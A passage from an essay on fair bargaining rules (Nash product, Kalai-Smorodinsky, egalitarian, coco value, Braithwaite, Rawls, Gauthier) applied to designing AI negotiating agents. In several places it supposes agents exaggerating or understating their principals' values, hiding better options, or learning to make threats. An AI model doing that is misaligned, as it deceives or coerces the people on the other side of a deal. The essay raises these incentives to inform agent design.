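| Sum | 14 to 20 | 4 to −2 | 18 |
| Nash product | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.2 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| Egalitarian | 6.75 | 6.75 | 13.5 |

Equalizing the gains reduces the total by a quarter here, because the easiest way to help Jack is to let him keep the knife, which is worth three times as much to Bill as to him. Maximizing the product reduces the total by only 1 unit out of 18. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of a similar general claim, that Nash's solution is a compromise between maximizing the sum and equalizing the gains but leans towards the sum.

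The missing unit is lost when Bill gives Jack the ball, which is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, find this odd and show that Bill and Jack wouldn't do it if they only swapped one item for another and both had to gain from each swap. They would stop at (14, 4), which is also the best for Jack of the deals with the highest total. The ball makes sense as a clumsy payment, because Bill gains far more than Jack and has no money to give him.

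### Nash's conditions

Nash's paper starts with conditions that a fair bargain between rational people should meet and proves that only the product rule meets them all. Let S be the set of available pairs of gains, including lotteries, and let f(S) be the pair that a rule picks from it. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) states the conditions more explicitly than Nash did, roughly as follows.

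- Pareto optimality: the rule picks only Pareto-optimal deals. If x and y are in S, y ≥ x and y ≠ x, then f(S) ≠ x.
- Symmetry: if the two parties are in the same position, they gain the same. If (b, a) is in S whenever (a, b) is, then f₁(S) = f₂(S).
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's numbers by a constant doesn't change the deal. If T consists of the pairs (c₁x₁, c₂x₂) for all x in S, with c₁ and c₂ positive, then f(T) = (c₁f₁(S), c₂f₂(S)).
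- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule didn't pick makes no difference. If S is part of T and f(T) is in S, then f(S) = f(T).

Nash interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance holds because utilities represent a person's choices among gambles, and those choices don't fix the unit. Nash defends independence by arguing that two people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the alternatives, and that keeping the promise shouldn't change the bargain.

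The barter illustrates the proof. Because of scale invariance, we can divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, so that the deal with the highest product becomes (1, 1). On the new scale, the gains in any available deal sum to at most 2. For example, (14, 4) becomes (1.17, 0.8), which sums to 1.97, and (6, 7) becomes (0.5, 1.4), which sums to 1.9.

No deal can have a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery that gave (1, 1) most of the time and that deal occasionally would have a product above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the highest product.

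We can draw a square that contains all the available deals, is symmetric between the two people, and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1). The real set of deals is smaller but still includes (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is the answer there too. Multiplying back by 12 and 5 gives (12, 5).

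The proof also shows that Nash's bargain, which has the highest product of gains, has the highest sum once a unit of Jack's gain counts as 2.4 units of Bill's. A utilitarian would choose such a weight by judging how much the gains matter to each person, whereas in Nash's solution it comes from the set of available deals.

Roth found that Pareto optimality doesn't need to be assumed separately if the rule always gives both parties a positive gain. Suppose a rule picked a deal z when a better deal t was available. We can shrink each party's scale until t lands where z was. The shrunken set still contains z, and it lies inside the original set if the parties can always discard some of their gains. Independence then requires the rule to pick z again, but scale invariance requires it to pick the shrunken version of z, which is a different deal because both gains in z are positive.

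Dropping symmetry instead leads to a weighted product, x^α · y^(1−α). *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) interprets the weights as bargaining power and derives them from patience. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, a party that discounts the future at half the other's rate gets twice the weight if the offers follow one another quickly. The deal moves to (14, 4) if Bill's weight is twice Jack's, and to (9, 6) if Jack's is twice Bill's. A developer could therefore train agents to maximize a product weighted by the parties' bargaining power, or keep the weights equal and ignore differences in power.

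### The objection to independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a different condition. The objection behind it is easiest to see in an example where each party can gain at most 1. In the first situation, the parties can have (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery among these, and Nash's solution is (0.75, 0.75). In the second, they can have (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) or any lottery among these.

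In the second situation, whatever the first party gets, the second party can get at least as much as before, and usually more. For example, when the first party gets 0.75, the second party's maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.775. But Nash's solution is now (1, 0.7), so the second party gets less. The rule that maximises the sum also picks (1, 0.7), because its total of 1.7 is more than the 1.5 from (0.75, 0.75).

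Kalai and Smorodinsky require that this never happen. Their condition, individual monotonicity, compares two situations, S and T, in which the first party's best possible gain is the same. If the second party can get at least as much in T as in S whatever gain the first party demands, then the rule must give the second party at least as much in T as in S. The same must hold with the parties reversed. In the example, their rule gives both parties 0.75 in the first situation and about 0.77 in the second.

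Their rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Vartiainen's proof resembles Nash's but starts with a smaller problem and extends it to the full one. Vartiainen first rescales the gains so that each party's best possible gain is 1. Let k be the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both gain equally. The smaller problem contains only (1, 0), (0, 1), k and the lotteries among them, and the parties may also throw gains away. This problem is symmetric, so its solution is k. Restoring the other deals leaves each party's best possible gain unchanged, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Since k is Pareto-optimal in the full problem, neither can gain, so the solution is still k.

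Monotonicity matters for agents that have to disclose their options. If new deals can hurt a party, its agent has a reason to hide them, and the other side may never learn that a better agreement was possible. But because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates independence, Bill's agent could gain by making Jack's best deals impossible. Suppose Bill persuades Jack to rule out every deal in which Jack gains more than 5. Nash's bargain is still available, so the outcome under Nash's rule doesn't change. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Jack's best possible gain falls from 8.5 to 5, and the outcome moves from (11.2, 5.3) to about (14.1, 3.9). Removing deals such as (2, 8) hurts Jack even though neither rule would have picked them.

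How convincing each condition is depends on who chooses the solution. Vartiainen considers independence especially appropriate when an arbitrator proposes it, because independence resembles the consistency we expect from a single decision-maker. When the parties bargain for themselves, an option they will never use can still have strategic value. A developer who trains the agents on both sides is more like an arbitrator than a bargaining party.

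### Equal gains and a stronger condition

Individual monotonicity applies only when one party's best possible gain stays the same. A stronger condition drops that restriction and requires that adding possible deals never hurts either party: if S is part of T, then f₁(T) ≥ f₁(S) and f₂(T) ≥ f₂(S). Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) characterised the rules that divide gains in a fixed ratio, including the equal-gains rule, where the ratio is one to one.

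Strong monotonicity, together with symmetry and Pareto optimality, leads to equal gains. Suppose x is the most each party can gain in some problem if both gain equally. Now consider a square of deals in which each party can get anything from 0 to x, whatever the other gets. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, both get x in the square. The original problem contains this square, so by strong monotonicity both must get at least x there too. They can't both get more, so the rule picks (x, x). For Bill and Jack, x is 6.75.

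The egalitarian rule can waste possible gains. Suppose that Jack can't gain more than 3 from any deal and Bill can gain up to 10 without reducing Jack's gain. Equal gains are then (3, 3), although (10, 3) is available. The rule only avoids deals that could be improved for both parties at once. A developer could fix this by letting Bill take the extra 7, but the modified rule would no longer be strongly monotonic. If new deals made any division of 13 possible, Bill's gain would fall from 10 to 6.5.

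The rule also gives up scale invariance, because equalising Bill's and Jack's gains requires a common scale. Vartiainen concludes that the rule is hard to justify as a description of behaviour, and that strong monotonicity is too demanding a condition. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) explicitly accept comparing players' gains on a common scale, and extend equal compensation to larger groups whose members can also cooperate in smaller coalitions.

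This table shows which conditions each rule meets when there are two parties, assuming the sum rule breaks ties in favor of the most equal deal.

| Condition | Sum | Nash product | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
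| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody does worse than with no deal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sum does badly in this table, but the table lists conditions that interest bargaining theorists, and other conditions favour the sum. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (1997) compares four procedures for negotiating over several issues. It proves that the equally weighted sum is the only efficient and symmetric rule that gives the same result under all four. The barter suggests why this result is plausible. To maximise the sum, Bill and Jack can decide who gets the pen without considering the ball. Under the product, the ball goes to Jack only because Bill gains so much from the other items.

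### Multiplying Jack's values by ten

Nash notes that the units in the table are arbitrary. Suppose we multiply all of Jack's values by ten, so that the book is worth 40 to him and the pen 10. This changes neither his preferences nor the items. The next table shows the deal under each rule after the change, with Jack's gains converted back to the original units for comparison.

| Rule | Original deal | Deal after the change |
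|---|---|---|
| Sum | (14, 4) to (20, −2) | (−2, 9) to (−12, 10) |
| Nash product | (12, 5) | (12, 5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.2, 5.3) | (11.2, 5.3) |
| Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) | (16.4, 1.6) |

To maximise the sum, Bill must now give Jack all five of Bill's items. The sum is the same whether Jack gives Bill the pen in return or keeps it, because the pen is worth 10 to each of them on the new scale. Bill loses 2 if he gets the pen and 12 if he doesn't, so he would refuse either deal. A developer could add the rule that nobody may do worse than with no deal, but this would help Bill very little. The highest sum that meets the rule gives Bill a gain of 0 and Jack a gain of 85 on the new scale.

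The egalitarian rule moves the deal in the opposite direction. Jack's gains now look ten times as large, so he needs much less to match Bill's. If agents report their principals' values, an agent therefore has reason to exaggerate them under the sum and understate them under the egalitarian rule. Inflating all the values by the same factor does not change the deal under the product or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but an agent could still lie about which items its principal likes best.

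The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* describes how economists usually take scale invariance to mean that a rule involves no interpersonal comparison. That is an advantage for a developer who doesn't know how to compare one user's values with another's. But suppose Jack's numbers are ten times as large because the items matter ten times as much to Jack, who owns almost nothing else. The product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still give the same deal as before, because they ignore the scale of his numbers whether it reflects a choice of units or a real difference in need.

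### Giving Bill and Jack money

The case for the sum is much stronger when the parties can pay each other. Suppose Bill and Jack have money, and each values a unit of it at 1. They can then take any deal with a total gain of 18 and divide that gain as they like.

All three bargaining rules then give (9, 9). The product of two numbers that add up to 18 is highest when they are equal. Each party's best possible gain is now 18, so equal fractions are also equal amounts. And the egalitarian rule divides 18 equally by definition. Nash already noted that money has this effect, and Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions coincide when side payments are possible. (Ehud Kalai is also the Kalai of the 1975 and 1977 papers.)

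The best argument for training agents on the summed payoff and dividing the total afterwards is that if the total is below 18, some other deal with a payment would be better for both people. Both therefore have a reason to want the total as high as possible, whatever they think about fairness. Bill could give Jack the book and a payment of 9 for the pen, the toy and the knife. If he also gives Jack the whip and the bat, he needs to pay only 5.

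Weiß and Helmedag notice that Bill might not welcome the introduction of money, since under Nash's solution he gains 12 without it and only 9 with it. Money adds possibilities and removes none, but Bill is worse off, a kind of result that strong monotonicity rules out. Bill's gain also falls under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from 11.2 to 9. Under the egalitarian rule, money raises each person's gain from 6.75 to 9.

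If Bill and Jack have already agreed on the barter when money becomes available, Bill can insist on it as the new disagreement point. They then have only 1 more unit of gain to share and end up at (12.5, 5.5). If they started from the egalitarian barter instead, they would have 4.5 units left to share and would reach (9, 9). Even with perfect side payments, the order of negotiation can matter under Nash's rule. A developer who wants every pair of agents to end up at (9, 9) has to specify that the payment covers the whole gain from trade, including what the parties could have achieved without money.

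### When payments can't do the work

In many cases the parties can't pay each other. The supermarket and the bakery had a fixed price list, and two colleagues whose assistants are negotiating a meeting time are unlikely to pay each other for the inconvenience. When there are no such payments, an agent that maximises the total also decides who gets what.

Payments may also lose some of their value on the way. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* models such transfers, with free transfers and no transfers as the two extremes. In the barter, suppose that fees take half of every payment, so that Jack receives 1 for every 2 that Bill pays.

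| Rule | No payments | Half of each payment lost | Free payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | (12, 5) | (11, 5.5) | (9, 9) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.2, 5.3) | (9.9, 6.05) | (9, 9) |
| Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) | (7.3, 7.3) | (9, 9) |

An agent trained to maximize the sum is indifferent to a payment that carries no fee. But any fee, even 1%, reduces the total, so the agent would resist the payments that were supposed to make its deals fair.

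The payment also has to be enforceable. Once Bill has the pen, the toy and the knife, he gains nothing more by paying Jack. Jack has little reason to rely on a promise to share the surplus later unless a contract, an escrow account or the need to trade again backs it. The developer therefore has to build the payment into the agreement, so that neither side can take the goods without making the transfer.

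Money may also be worth more to one person than to the other. Suppose a unit of money is still worth 1 to Bill but 2 to Jack, who is poorer. The three rules no longer give the same division. Under the product rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Bill gains 9.5 and Jack gains 19, which is equivalent to 9.5 units of money each. Under the egalitarian rule, each gains about 12.7, but Jack's gain is equivalent to only 6.3 units of money, half as much as Bill's, because each unit does Jack more good. Maximising the sum requires Bill to keep paying Jack until Bill's money runs out or becomes as valuable to Bill as to Jack.

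A developer can avoid this by adding up money instead of wellbeing. The total then no longer depends on who has the money, and the agents can maximise it and split it as before. This may be enough for two companies of similar size. But if the agents represent a landlord and a tenant who is behind on the rent, it means counting an extra hundred dollars as equally good whichever of them gets it, which is a moral judgement even if the agent's reward is stated in dollars.

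### The coco value

In the barter, the disagreement point is simple because neither person can affect the other without a trade. Often, though, parties can help or harm each other even without an agreement. Kalai and Kalai extend the side-payment argument to these cases with the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

In the example, two hot-dog vendors must each choose between the airport, with 80 customers a day, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. The table gives their daily profits, with Vendor 1's first.

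| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn (300, 100). Their combined earnings are highest, at 680, when Vendor 1 is alone at the beach. If the vendors' agents maximised this total, Vendor 2 would earn 80 at the airport, 20 less than without an agreement. If the vendors can alternate but not pay each other, Nash's solution is to take turns at the beach, which earns them (420, 140) on average.

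To find the coco value, split the game into two parts. Write a and b for the vendors' profits in any cell of the table. In the cooperative part, each vendor gets the average, (a + b)/2, so both want the same thing, and the best they can do is 340 each. In the competitive part, Vendor 1 gets (a − b)/2 and Vendor 2 loses the same amount. Vendor 1 tries to make this number large and Vendor 2 tries to make it small. Both go to the beach, where it is 100. The coco value adds the two parts together:

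Vendor 1: 340 + 100 = 440

Vendor 2: 340 − 100 = 240

Vendor 1 works alone at the beach, earns 600 and pays 160 of it to Vendor 2. Each vendor ends up with 140 more than they would have had without an agreement.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an even simpler case. One player can decline, leaving both with nothing, or give up $1 so that the other gets $3. Under the coco value, the first player gives up the $1 and the other pays $2 in return, so each gains $1.

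The formula is attractive for software agents because it always leads to the largest total, is efficient to compute, and never gives a player less for revealing an additional strategy (a form of monotonicity). In 2013, Eric Sodomka and colleagues used it to build Coco-Q, a learning algorithm for games that unfold over many steps.

But the coco value needs everything the simpler side-payment argument needed, including binding agreements and money that is worth the same to both parties at every level of wealth. It also works only for two players, because its competitive part relies on a solution that exists only for two-player contests. Kalai and Kalai can handle some private information, but only about facts that both sides can check afterwards. That would include forecasts of the weather at the beach, but not how much someone enjoys owning a painting.

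The coco value also makes the division depend on the parties' competitive strength. Vendor 1 ends up $200 ahead of Vendor 2 because Vendor 1 would be $200 ahead if they competed. If Vendor 1 gained a new way to hurt Vendor 2's business at little cost, the competitive part of the game would shift in Vendor 1's favour. Vendor 2 would then receive less, even if Vendor 1 never carried out the threat.

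## Braithwaite's two musicians: whether bargaining power should count

The coco value gives more to the party that would win a contest. Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, defended a similar method as fair in a lecture in December 1954. In the printed version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he arbitrates between two neighbours whose playing disturbs each other. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, have to agree on who plays on which evenings.

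The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives each man a payoff for each kind of evening, from 0 for his worst to 1 for his best.

| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Both men like playing alone best and listening to the other second best. Luke's worst outcome is a piano and a trumpet at once, while Matthew's is silence. If the talks fail and both play every night, only Luke gets his worst outcome. The encyclopedia calls this Matthew's threat advantage. Failure is less bad for him, so he can press for a better deal.

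### Twenty-six evenings to seventeen

Braithwaite gives Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17. *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) explains his method, which builds on work by Howard Raiffa. Braithwaite first supposes that each man cares only about how far ahead of the other he is, and works out what they would do in that contest. He then raises both men's payoffs by equal amounts until they can't both do better.

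This requires a common scale, which Braithwaite finds by comparing two plans for each man. The safest plan guarantees him the highest average payoff whatever his neighbour does. Luke's is to play on a quarter of evenings, chosen at random, and Matthew's is to play on a fifth. The most hostile plan keeps the neighbour's best attainable average as low as possible. Luke's is to play on nine evenings in ten, and Matthew's is to play on five in eight. Braithwaite assumes that each man benefits equally from switching from his safest plan to his most hostile one while the other stays with his safest. With the payoffs in the table, the switch raises Luke's average by 0.368 and Matthew's by 0.307, a ratio of 6 to 5. Multiplying Luke's payoffs by 5 and Matthew's by 6 makes these gains equal.

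On the new scale, both men play every evening in the contest, because playing improves each man's relative position whatever the other does. The disagreement point is therefore the noise of both playing at once. If Luke plays alone on a fraction p of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, Luke's gain over the noise is 5(1 + p)/2 and Matthew's is 2(8 − 7p)/3. These gains are equal when p is 17/43, which confirms Braithwaite's figures.

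Suppes admired the lecture but found the common scale hard to accept. Braithwaite defends the scale almost entirely with geometry, and Suppes doubted that two quarrelling neighbours would care much about geometric arguments.

Other rules divide the evenings differently. The next table shows how many of the 43 evenings Luke gets if we measure gains from the noise, as Braithwaite does, and if we measure them from silence.

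| Rule | Luke's evenings, from noise | Luke's evenings, from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 |
| Nash product | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| Equal gains, original scales | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 15.6 | 18.7 |
| Equal gains, Braithwaite's scale | 17 | 26 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* give three of the results from noise as fractions, but misprint the Kalai-Smorodinsky shares of 4/11 and 7/11 as 4/14 and 7/14.

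On Braithwaite's scale, starting from silence exactly reverses the division, so Matthew's larger share on that scale is due entirely to the starting point. The Nash product gives him more than half from either starting point, because he minds listening much more than Luke does. Matthew finds an evening of piano barely better than noise, while Luke ranks an evening of trumpet halfway between the noise and his own playing. Maximising the sum ignores threats, but it gives Matthew every evening for the same reason.

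### Rawls's objection

John Rawls responded to Braithwaite in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958): "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." Rawls changes the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke, now a violinist, plays at the same time. Under Braithwaite's analysis, Matthew then gets to play as often as he likes. He already has everything he wants without an agreement, so any agreement that gives him fewer evenings makes him worse off.

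Rawls thinks the mistake is to start from the particular case, taking everyone's preferences and positions as they happen to be. In his procedure, people first agree on the principles by which they will judge complaints, knowing that the same principles will bind them later in circumstances they can't foresee. Each person therefore chooses principles as if an enemy were going to assign their place. Neighbours who didn't know which of them could better stand the noise would have little reason to reward whoever could. Rawls later developed this procedure into the original position, where the parties know nothing about their own personal characteristics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains.

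Rawls objects to using game theory to define fairness, but not to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. In a much later book, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls extends the objection beyond threats, to political power, wealth and native endowments. But the principles Rawls has in mind there apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions. A country could tax and regulate as Rawls recommends and still let a supermarket and a bakery haggle over deliveries. Someone who wants every contract to ignore wealth and talent needs a further argument.

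### Seventy dollars, or eighty

A simpler case shows how bargaining power affects the division under each rule. A and B can share $100 if they agree. If they don't, A has $40 and B has nothing, so cooperation creates a surplus of $60. The Nash product, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and equal gains all split that surplus evenly, as they did once Bill and Jack could pay each other, so A gets $70 and B gets $30. Maximizing the sum doesn't select a division, because the total is $100 however they divide the money.

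If A gets x dollars, a Nash product with two thirds of the weight on A is

(x − 40)^(2/3) · (100 − x)^(1/3).

It gives A two thirds of the surplus, so A gets $80 and B gets $20. A developer who chose these weights would have to explain why A deserves the larger one. But the same division can happen without anyone choosing weights, if A is more patient or B is more afraid of losing.

Take patience first, and leave A's $40 aside for a moment. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, let a dollar one round later be worth 95 cents to A and 90 cents to B. Let a be A's share when A proposes and b be B's share when B proposes. A has to offer B what B could get by waiting a round, so a = 1 − 0.9b. In the same way, b = 1 − 0.95a. Solving the two equations gives

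a = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69.

A therefore gets about 69% when A moves first and about 66% when B does. If offers come faster while the parties stay as impatient per day as before, the advantage of moving first disappears and A's share settles at about 67%. Software agents that exchange offers in milliseconds would thus gain nothing from going first, but the more patient agent would still benefit from its patience.

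This is the link between patience and the weights in the Nash product that Vartiainen described. Binmore's *Social Contract II* (1988) points out that the weights don't measure skill, because the model assumes that both parties bargain perfectly. If A also receives the $40 as income during the talks, A ends up with roughly $80, which is the $40 plus about two thirds of the remaining $60.

Now suppose that the parties are equally patient but B is risk-averse and values a gain of y dollars at √y. B is then as happy with a certain $25 as with a 50% chance of $100. The Nash product gives the risk-averse party only a third of the surplus, as in Garrido-Merchán's example of the pie, so B again gets $20 and A gets $80.

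To see why, start from $70 and $30, where each party gains $30. Moving a dollar from B to A raises A's gain by about 3.3%. It lowers the value of B's gain by only about 1.7%, because a square root changes half as fast in percentage terms. The product therefore goes up, and it keeps rising until A's gain is twice B's. There is also an intuitive explanation. If the talks might collapse, a party that dreads ending up with nothing will concede more to avoid that risk. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves in the same direction, to about $77 and $23. (These results are for agreements with certain outcomes. When the agreement itself is risky, a risk-averse party can sometimes do better.)

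The Nash product is scale-invariant, so the division doesn't depend on how much money matters to B overall, but B still gets less because each further dollar matters less to B than the one before. A poor person may be risk-averse because the first few dollars matter so much, and Nash's rule gives that person less. A developer can avoid this by multiplying gains in dollars instead of gains in preference, which brings the division back to $70 and $30.

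### Gauthier, Barry and Binmore

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. He restricts where the bargaining can start because "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*). Before the bargaining begins, he excludes anything people have obtained by making others worse off. This condition goes back to John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others.

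In Braithwaite's example, if Luke is already at the piano, Matthew would rather listen, at 2/9, than play over him, at 1/9. Playing would lower Matthew's payoff slightly and reduce Luke's to zero, so Matthew's only reason to do it is to get better terms. Both playing at once therefore seems to be the sort of starting point that Gauthier's condition is meant to exclude.

In Gauthier's account, each party begins from an acceptable starting point, claims the most it could get, and then makes a concession. Gauthier argues that rational people would keep the largest concession as small as possible, where a concession is measured as a fraction of what the party stood to gain. With two parties, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. In the example with $100, A claims $100 and B claims $60. Each could gain $60 and gives up half of that.

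Binmore, an economist who also wants to base morality on self-interest, rejects most of this. Gauthier calls threats idle because rational bargainers never carry them out. Binmore replies that their agreement still depends on what would happen without one. A threat can therefore change the terms without being carried out, but only if it is credible, meaning that carrying it out would be in the threatening party's interest when the time came. Matthew's threat to drown out the piano isn't credible on any single evening unless he can commit himself to it. Binmore's argument therefore also counts against using the noise as the baseline, because Luke needn't believe the threat rather than because the threat is unfair.

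Binmore also thinks Gauthier gives no good reason to measure concessions as fractions, and he is uneasy with the idea that a theorist can choose the starting point at all. On this view, the starting point is a fact about the parties' situation.

Binmore nevertheless agrees with Rawls that Nash's rule has no ethical merit. Ethical decisions require us to compare how much things matter to different people, and Nash's conditions exclude such comparisons. Binmore uses the rule only to predict what self-interested people would agree to, and writes that "the only issue is whether the result is accurate." On this reading, Rawls's footnote and Nash's theorem conflict only when a developer takes a formula that predicts the outcome of bargaining and trains agents on it because it looks fair.

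The political philosopher Brian Barry goes further than Gauthier. His *Theories of Justice* (1989) discusses the musicians at length under the heading "Don't shoot the trumpeter!". According to Pelligra's *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, Barry rejects the whole idea that justice is whatever bargain benefits everyone, because such a bargain carries over any inequality in the parties' positions. Pelligra gives the example of a worker who accepts compulsory overtime for fear of losing a contract. The company and the worker both do better than they would if the contract ended, but the worker has far more to lose. Barry instead looks for principles that well-informed people in an equal position couldn't reasonably reject.

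In an earlier essay on Braithwaite's case, Barry complained that all the standard solutions divide utility when the neighbours could divide opportunities. The simplest way to divide opportunities would be to give each man the same number of evenings to play, whatever he thinks of the other's music. This rule needs neither a disagreement point nor a common scale. It also ignores how much Matthew suffers from having to listen, which a utilitarian would consider its main defect.

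### Clients, windows and stolen money

Whether A should get more than half of the $100 seems to depend on where the $40 comes from.

Suppose another client has offered A $40 for the same day's work. A gives up that offer by working with B, so there is a good case for giving A $40 first and sharing only the $60 they gain by working together. But one could also argue that the offer entitles A only to a deal worth at least $40, and an even split of the whole $100 would give A $50.

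In Binmore's analysis, rational bargainers might reach either division, depending on when A would get the $40. If A gets it only by walking out for good, a threat to leave isn't credible, because A would be giving up $50 to get $40. The parties then split the $100 evenly. The outside offer only sets a minimum for A's share, so if it were $60, A would get $60 and B would get $40. If A instead receives the $40 while the talks continue, as a union might receive strike pay, the disagreement point is $40 for A and nothing for B, and the division is $70 and $30. Binmore notes that labour economists have usually used the walk-out payoffs as the disagreement point, and finds little to justify the practice. An AI developer who sets the disagreement point to a party's best alternative makes the same choice, and favours the party with the better alternative more than Binmore's model would.

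Treating the offer as a floor also reduces waste. If each extra dollar in an outside offer raises A's share by 50 cents, A can profit by spending up to $20 to obtain a $40 offer it never intends to accept. With a floor, an offer below $50 is worth nothing to A in this negotiation.

Now suppose A has no other client but can break B's window, at a cost to B of $40. If gains are measured from the outcome where A breaks the window, dividing them equally again gives A $70 and B $30. The argument for respecting the client's offer doesn't apply here, because A gives up nothing of value by leaving the window alone. A fair rule can start from zero for both and divide the money evenly. Developers also have a practical reason to use this rule, because agents trained to measure gains from the outcome if threats are carried out will learn that making threats gets them a larger share.

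In a third version, A has $40 because A stole it from B last year. The fair starting point is then $0 for A and $40 for B, and equal gains from there give A $30 and B $70. But A still has the money and will refuse any deal worth less than $40, so B can get at most $60 by agreement and needs a court to get more.

Many advantages are harder to classify. A may be patient because of an inheritance, or have a better outside offer because of a rare talent. Gauthier lets people bring their talents to the bargain, while Rawls, in his later work, wants neither talent nor inherited wealth to influence an agreement on society's basic principles. A developer can't settle this disagreement by choosing between the product and the minimum, because both rules take the starting point as given.

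### What the stronger party gets out of it

Rawls's later work measures everyone's gains from an equal division of income and wealth rather than from their actual situation. If A and B start from equality, they split the $100 evenly. But if A had an honest offer of $60, A would reject the $50. Binmore makes the same criticism more generally: because Rawls's parties don't begin from any actual state of affairs, nothing in his theory ensures that everyone gains by joining. Binmore argues that a morality that relies on consent can't move a society away from a Pareto-optimal outcome, because at least one person would lose and refuse to cooperate.

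This doesn't mean that the weak must accept what they have now. Binmore asks why people without basic necessities should respect the property of the rich if they have the power to do something about it. If they have that power, the existing distribution is less stable than it looks, and the rich may have more to gain from an agreement than they think.

Developers should record two numbers for each party, although reports of negotiations usually give only one. The first is the baseline for measuring gains, which should leave out threats and stolen goods. The second is the least the party would accept. The agent can then look for the fairest deal that meets both parties' minimums. With the client's $40 or the threat to the window, an even split meets both minimums, and A gains from it. With the stolen $40, A gets $40 and B gets $60, which is still unfair to B but less so than giving A $70 and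 B $30.

This method doesn't work on Rawls's drummer, because he will accept nothing less than playing every evening. Luke could pay him to stop, or a landlord could impose quiet hours. The drummer might also accept a general rule against noise if he expected to need its protection one day. People in Rawls's original procedure agree for a similar reason.

A firm whose agents negotiate thousands of contracts is in a similar position. If it has A's advantage in half of them and B's disadvantage in the other half, it averages $50 per contract under either the 70–30 division or an even split. With even splits, it also saves what it would have spent collecting outside offers and making threats. But a firm with the advantage in nine contracts out of ten averages $66 under the 70–30 division, so it would lose $16 per contract by agreeing to even splits.

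## Nagel's two children: whether the worse off should come first

A firm that usually has the upper hand has no selfish reason to agree to even splits, but may have a moral one if the other party is worse off. In *The Justification of Equality*, a 1977 lecture, Nagel uses a family decision to test how much being worse off should count. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The parent is changing jobs and can move the family either to an expensive city or to a semi-rural suburb. In the city, the disabled child would get special treatment and schooling, but the family would be poorer and the neighbourhood dangerous. In the suburb, the healthy child, who loves sports and nature, would flourish.

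Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Treatment in the city would make the disabled child less miserable, but not happy. The parent cannot compensate whichever child loses out. Neither child has any bargaining power, so the question is only a moral one. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, although other considerations could outweigh this urgency.

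In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) takes up the case and gives figures for a choice of this kind, where each unit is an equally large benefit to whoever receives it. The healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, compared with 25 and 9 in the suburb.

A utilitarian adds these up and chooses the suburb, by 34 to 30. Maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible, favors the city, because 10 is more than 9. An egalitarian in Parfit's sense thinks inequality is bad in itself, and so prefers the city's gap of 10 to the suburb's gap of 16. But nearly all egalitarians also care about the total, and Parfit complains that they have no principled way to weigh equality against it. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and could choose either, depending on how much more it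 matters.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

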